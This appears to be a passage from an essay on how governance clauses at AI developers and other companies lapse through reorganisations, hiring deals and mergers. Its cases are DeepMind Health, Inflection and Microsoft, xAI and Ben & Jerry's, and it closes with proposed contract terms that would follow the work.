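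Anthropic's trustees hold no shares, so nobody can buy their consent with a higher share price, which was the problem with the founders in the robotics example. But they also have no dividends to pay for their own experts, and less reason than an owner to study the company every week. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), Anthropic has set aside 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $55 billion at the offer price, for a public benefit fund, but these shares carry no general votes. If the trust held them, it would be much more like a Danish foundation and could afford a staff. It would also gain about $550 million every time Anthropic's share price rose by 1 per cent, and *Not for Private Gain* objected to the OpenAI Foundation's bonus shares for the same reason.

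## Mergers, reorganisations and hiring deals that leave a clause behind

A governance clause binds a particular company, so it can lose its effect without a breach or a waiver if the work moves out of that company. Anthropic's trust, for example, elects the directors of one company. If a buyer licensed Anthropic's models and hired its researchers, the trust would keep all its rights over whatever remained. DeepMind's health unit left its clause behind in an internal reorganisation, and the AI start-up Inflection did so through a licence and a round of hiring. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, changed its legal form before it merged.

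### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind set up its health unit in February 2016 and appointed a panel of unpaid outsiders to review it. The unit's main product, Streams, was an app that used records from National Health Service (NHS) hospitals to alert staff to patients at risk of acute kidney injury. Patients had reason to ask what Google might do with their records, and the unit promised on its website that data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services".

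The reviewers had more freedom than most company advisers. In its last annual report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) wrote that its members had broad access to the unit's work and signed no non-disclosure agreements. They could choose their own experts at the company's expense, and they commissioned a legal opinion on the use of patient records and a security audit. They also urged the unit to publish its hospital contracts, which it did with some redactions. But they could only make recommendations, and a DeepMind executive had the final say over new members. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, members questioned their access to information and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google.

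In June 2018 the panel asked what DeepMind Health could do if Alphabet told it to break a promise. It recommended finding ways to make public commitments reliable even if the unit's managers changed or its owner overruled them. Five months later Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018), in *Scaling Streams with Google*, announced that the Streams team would join Google, and the panel came to an end. BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data* quotes the explanation that the panel had been a governance structure for a UK entity, which would now be part of something global. DeepMind doesn't seem to have broken any agreement with the panel, whose role was to review DeepMind Health, which soon no longer existed.

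The hospitals were in a better position because they had contracts. Dominic King, who led the Streams team, said the contracts would not move to Google without the hospitals' consent, according to Computer Weekly. The transfer took ten months, partly because Google had to renegotiate them. Digital Health's *Google Health ties up data agreements with NHS trusts* (2019) reported that five NHS trusts had signed with Google by September 2019. A sixth, Yeovil, ended its five-year agreement instead, according to Fierce Biotech's *DeepMind's health team makes the jump to Google*.

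The hospitals' consent did not bring back the panel whose job was to check on DeepMind's work for the public. Medical Device Network noted that Google had announced no plans for a similar body, or for publishing its NHS contracts as DeepMind had done. The website promise had also become hard to interpret, since Streams was now a Google product. Google said it would not associate patients' data with Google "accounts, products or services". Julia Powles, an academic critic of the project, called this "sleight of hand" in Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*. No published report shows that Google used the records for advertising, and the contracts left decisions about the data with the hospitals.

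### Microsoft and Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, co-founded Inflection in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman. It was a public benefit corporation, and its main product was a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024, four months after offering to hire OpenAI's staff, Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's employees. Press reports put the total price of the arrangement at about $650 million.

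Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the deal, and its *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes how the deal worked, with the prices blacked out. Microsoft made individual job offers to the staff, including Suleyman and Simonyan. It paid Inflection for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property, and paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any claims over the hiring. Microsoft also increased Inflection's credit line and assigned some of the engineers it had just hired to help Inflection through a transition period.

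Inflection remained a separate company and kept Pi, its models and its public benefit purpose. It appointed Sean White as its new chief executive and turned to selling AI to businesses. That August it limited free use of Pi to save computing power.

The public benefit duty stayed with Inflection, and Microsoft's directors had no such duty. Yet the CMA found that the team was continuing at least its consumer AI work inside Microsoft. Inflection's shareholders only had to accept money for a licence and a waiver, so nobody had to amend the company's charter or persuade them to abandon its mission.

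The CMA classed Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a "relevant merger situation", which gave it jurisdiction. Microsoft had argued that the deal was not a merger because it had hired people who chose to resign, it had set no minimum number of acceptances, and Inflection still controlled its own technology. But British merger law defines an enterprise as the activities of a business, whichever legal entity carries them on, and the CMA concluded that a team with the relevant know-how could be an enterprise even without other assets. It cleared the deal on 4 September 2024 because Inflection had too few users to be a serious competitor. Its remit did not cover what happened to Inflection's public purpose.

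Inflection's directors could probably have refused the deal on grounds of mission. Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Exempts PBC Directors from Revlon Duties* (2026) reports a ruling that directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation are exempt from the usual duty to get shareholders the best price when control changes hands. They may reject the highest bid for the public's benefit, but the ruling doesn't require a buyer to adopt the seller's purpose.

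### xAI drops its purpose before merging

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation with the stated aim of benefiting society and the environment. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* explains that Nevada law required a public report and a yearly assessment by an outsider.

xAI gave up the status on 9 May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI over its own departure from a charitable purpose. It made no announcement. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* credits CNBC with reporting the change the following year from state records. Even Musk's lawyers seem to have missed it, since they still described xAI as a public benefit corporation in court in May 2025.

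xAI had already given up its benefit corporation status, and the public-benefit duty that came with it, when it combined with X, Elon Musk's social network, in March 2025. SpaceX, his rocket company, absorbed the combined company in February 2026. If xAI had still been a benefit corporation, its shareholders would at least have had to consider what would happen to the duty.

The practical loss is hard to measure. The public could not have enforced the purpose in court, but it lost a yearly report that might have revealed something about how xAI was developing its models.

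### A comparison from outside technology: Ben & Jerry's

Ben & Jerry's had much stronger terms than any of these three companies. Unilever (2000) valued its purchase of the company at $326 million. In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which is on the independent directors' side, reads the merger agreement as letting the independent board block the chief executive's decisions on new products, marketing and trademark licences. On the same reading, Unilever could remove an independent director only if most of the others asked it to in writing. The memorandum quotes a Unilever lawyer, Ronald Soiefer, on how permanent these terms were: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

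In 2022 Unilever sold Ben & Jerry's Israeli business against the wishes of the brand's independent board, and the independent directors sued. They settled that December, and Unilever agreed to respect the board's authority and pay $25 million to charitable and human rights causes. The directors sued again in 2024, alleging that Unilever had blocked statements about Gaza and President Trump and forced out a sympathetic chief executive. Unilever denied censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

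In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, as The Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept 19.9 per cent (Marrow, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*). Ben & Jerry's then adopted a new code of conduct and a nine-year limit on directors' terms, which counted years already served. By late January six of the eight directors had gone, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that the remaining two had links to the parent company. Magnum called the changes standard corporate governance, in line with the merger agreement, but counting past service was a fairly direct way to remove long-serving directors.

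In August 2026 Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the directors' claims and part of an eighth (DairyReporter, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*, 2026). He ruled that the independent directors and the company's charitable foundation had no right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's. He relied on the agreement's "plain meaning" (Insurance Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026).

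The April 2000 version of the agreement, which Law Insider reproduces, suggests how this happened. Generally only the parties could enforce it, and they were two Unilever subsidiaries and Ben & Jerry's, which was about to become a third. There were some exceptions, such as letting individual directors sue over their own appointment or removal, but none covered the board's authority over the social mission. The parties restated the agreement that July, so the final wording may differ. But the ruling fits this reading, since several claims about control of the company survived, along with some about money.

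The dispute was still open in late 2026. Days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Ben Cohen, one of the founders, said the company had added the directors improperly (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*), while a company spokesperson said the merger agreement called for them. In September Magnum filed counterclaims accusing Mittal of breaching her duties. Her lawyers called the counterclaims intimidation. In October the founders were exploring a deal to make the brand employee-owned. Magnum answered that Ben & Jerry's was not for sale (Reuters, *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération*), and Cohen acknowledged he could do little except stir up public pressure.

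### Terms that move with the work

Lawyers usually handle a change of owner with a successor term, which binds whoever takes over a party's obligations. Ben & Jerry's had one, and it seems to have worked, because Magnum defends its conduct as consistent with the agreement and does not claim to be free of it. The Ben & Jerry's board lost most of its members anyway, so a successor term achieves little unless somebody outside the owner's control can enforce the rest of the contract.

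The NHS hospitals had that independence. Google needed their signatures, so each could bargain or leave, and Yeovil left. This is modest evidence, since the other five signed and nobody has shown that they won better terms by holding out. DeepMind could have protected the review panel in a similar way by writing it into the hospital contracts. Google would then have had to keep the panel or ask each hospital to give it up.

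A clause binding Inflection's successors would not have bound Microsoft, because Microsoft was not a successor. Inflection still existed and still owed its own duties. Any limits on Microsoft would have had to be in the licence it took from Inflection. MySQL's open-source licence, which outlasted Oracle's pledges, shows that this can work. Inflection had some leverage to ask for conditions, because Microsoft told the CMA it wanted the licence so that the staff it hired from Inflection could use their know-how without risking a lawsuit.

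But a licence covers existing technology, and the CMA observed that intellectual property in this field quickly loses value unless a skilled team keeps developing it. If Microsoft had accepted limits on Inflection's models in 2024, those limits would have mattered less each time the team trained a new model. To stay effective, they would have had to cover later models built by the same people, and Microsoft would probably have refused or paid much less.

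A hiring trigger would address this more directly. A developer's charter could bar it from licensing anything to a company that hires more than half its technical staff within a year, unless that company accepts the same governance clauses. The trigger should depend on the number of people hired, because Microsoft made its offers one by one and a clause about transferring a business might have missed them. It should restrict only the licence and leave staff free to change jobs, partly because California courts are hostile to contracts that stop them. The CMA's decision is some evidence that an outside body can tell when a business has moved with its people. No published governance clause seems to contain such a trigger, so there is no evidence yet on whether one would hold up.

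Who holds the clause would matter as much as its wording. Inflection and its shareholders sold Microsoft their possible claims over the hiring, and they would presumably have sold their rights under a clause triggered by hiring too. A payment owed to a charity, which the WhatsApp founders could have asked for, would be harder to waive, but investors would bear much of the cost. If $650 million was the most Microsoft would pay, a $200 million payment to charity would have left $450 million for Inflection and its backers. Investors who foresaw this would object to the term before investing.
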